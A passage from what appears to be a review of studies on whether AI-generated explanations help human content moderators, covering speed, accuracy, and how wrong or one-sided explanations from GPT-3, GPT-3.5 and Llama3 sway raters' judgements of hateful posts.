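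Explanations raised the workers' median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Showing only a group's name also added four seconds, without improving accuracy, and 56 per cent of the workers who saw it found the task mentally demanding, against 41 per cent of those who saw a full explanation. Zhang and colleagues argue that slower, more careful judgements are worth the time, though that may not be true for a platform with millions of posts.

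In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a general paragraph from the policy and 800 with a structured explanation. The structured explanation highlighted words in the post and tagged them, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison.

The moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, while the policy paragraphs did not save time. Accuracy did not change significantly with either. With structured explanations, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, three became slower and 13 did not change. All three who slowed down had seen the structured explanations first, when the posts were still unfamiliar. In a later survey, 84 per cent preferred the structured version.

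Crescenzi and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that structured explanations can make moderation faster and easier, but only the professionals got faster. The professionals saw tags, which show a moderator where to look, while the other group saw written implications, which are extra text to read and think about.

Tags also suit explicit posts best, since they cannot mark a belief the writer left out. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts, and expect these to improve accuracy but not speed.

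They had used annotations made by people, because the best available system for producing such tags had an F1 of only 53 per cent.

### When the explanation is wrong

A fluent but wrong warrant could persuade a moderator to remove a harmless remark by overstating what it implies, or to clear a demeaning one by making it seem innocent. Such errors are common enough to matter, since Llama3 got about two-thirds of the warrants wrong in the 2024 Italian test.

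Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue that each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, that it was not. They recruited 2,400 people to rate tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with or without these arguments.

| Explanation shown | Average rating, tweets labelled normal | Average rating, tweets labelled hateful |
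|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One-sided arguments moved the ratings by up to half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that these arguments led people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of tweets.

That figure is hard to interpret. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of its three raters differed from the verdict of the raters who saw no explanation. Different people took part in each round, so some verdicts would have changed anyway, and some changes may have been corrections. In one tweet, the writer says that people should ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4. Three others, who saw GPT-3's explanation that the tweet downplays Nazi ideology,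 rated it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the verdict to hateful. But they rated the explanation's persuasiveness at only 2 out of 5, so it may not have caused the change. The average ratings are stronger evidence because they pool many more judgements.

Wrong explanations also misled some crowd workers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-3.5 explained one implicitly toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8 per cent of the workers who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, against 55.4 per cent of those who saw none. This is a single post, but the difference is large. A machine-written explanation that correctly identified the stereotype in another post raised accuracy by 20.5 percentage points, so explanations influenced workers whether or not they were correct.

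The professionals seem to have been harder to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately put wrong tags on a fifth of the posts, half of them harmless and half hateful. The tags on one post marked the writer's own partner as the target of an insult aimed at a religious group. The professionals' accuracy on these posts did not change significantly.

This is only partly reassuring. A moderator can check a tag against the words it highlights but can't check a warrant this way, because the warrant is not in the post. None of the three experiments gave professional moderators wrong free-text warrants for implicit posts. The machine-written explanations came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now old. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

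Showing both arguments may reduce the risk. When people saw them side by side, average ratings were almost unchanged, and longer step-by-step versions changed fewer verdicts than short ones. But the longer pairs averaged 173 words per tweet, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them did not scroll to the end. A moderator who read both arguments about the hiring sentence would still need to know what the firm had proposed.
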